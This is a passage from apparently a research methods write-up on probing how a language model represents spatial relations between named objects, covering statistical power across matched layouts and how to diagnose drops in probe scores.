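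Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the layer and the prompt format. The closing list of names can follow a story, a caption or a template, so the probe can always read the same kind of position. The type score should cover only linked pairs, so that a perfect map scores 1.

Using the same 50 layouts in steps 1 to 6 also makes small drops easier to detect. If scores vary between layouts with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a layout's scores at two steps have correlation $r$, the standard error of the average drop over $n$ layouts is

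$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $n = 50$, this is 0.04 for unrelated layouts ($r = 0$) but 0.02 if $r = 0.75$. A drop of 0.06 could easily be chance in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Suppose the type score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 at step 5. After checking the stories for errors, the researcher can train a second probe on other stories of the same kind. If the second probe scores 0.9, the model still represents the directions, but in a different part of its activation space. If it also scores 0.6, the researcher can ask the model where the objects are. Wrong answers would suggest that the stories are harder to understand. If the answers are as good as before, the model must be getting the information from somewhere else, or in a form that the probe can't read.

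In step 4, the existence score is worth examining separately because *ball* and *shirt* are still linked but their names no longer appear in the same sentence. If the existence score falls sharply while the type score stays about the same, the earlier existence scores probably depended heavily on shared sentences.

The changes may also interact. Unrelated sentences might do little harm when added to the original templates but make pronouns much harder to follow. When a step causes a large drop, the researcher should therefore test that change alone on the original templates.

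The last step is the hardest to interpret because the captions describe different scenes, so the layouts are no longer matched. The researcher can split this step in two by first replacing the objects in the captions with names from the original pool, wherever the result still makes sense. For example, "A grey bus is in front of a grey train" keeps the caption's structure but uses familiar names. If the score drops only when the captions' own nouns are restored, the new vocabulary is the likely cause. If it already drops with the familiar names, the more likely cause is the captions' structure or their annotations.
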